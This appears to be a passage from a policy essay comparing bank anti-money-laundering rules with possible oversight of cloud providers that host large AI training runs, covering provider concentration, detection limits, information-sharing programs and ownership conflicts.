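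Cloud computing has no common standard of this kind, so a provider of ordinary servers risks losing customers to foreign companies that don't ask customers for information. Large AI training is closer to banking, because foreign providers need advanced chips just as foreign banks need dollars. That would change if Chinese companies could make enough good chips and sell them abroad.

Cloud computing is more concentrated than banking. A regulator could visit the four large American providers and the main neoclouds in a few months, which no agency could do with thousands of banks. But a company that runs the government's computers would be at least as hard to punish as HSBC was. A penalty that slows growth, such as a limit on new data centers, would be easier to use than one that shuts a provider down, but it would need new legislation.

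Banks find it hard to recognise crime in their own records, as the 7,000 alerts that led to nine reports suggest. A cloud provider can measure the size of a training run more reliably than a bank can tell whether a payment is legitimate, but the provider's records don't show whether the model is dangerous.

Banks also have legal ways to pool information. More than 7,200 financial institutions have registered to share information with each other about suspected laundering, and they referred to this program in over 65,000 SARs in fiscal 2025. FinCEN can also send a suspect's name to nearly 14,000 institutions and ask whether they hold an account. Cloud providers would need both arrangements to catch a training run split among several of them, but antitrust law and the Stored Communications Act are currently obstacles.

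**Ownership.** The companies that own US banks generally can't hold more than 5 percent of the voting shares of an ordinary business, so a bank seldom gains much when a customer's share price rises. Microsoft, Amazon and Google, by contrast, each own part of a leading AI developer. A bank can have a similar conflict if it has lent a customer a lot of money, but its examiners review large loans and can make it recognise a loss. No official is responsible for checking whether a cloud provider is as strict with a customer it partly owns as with its other customers.
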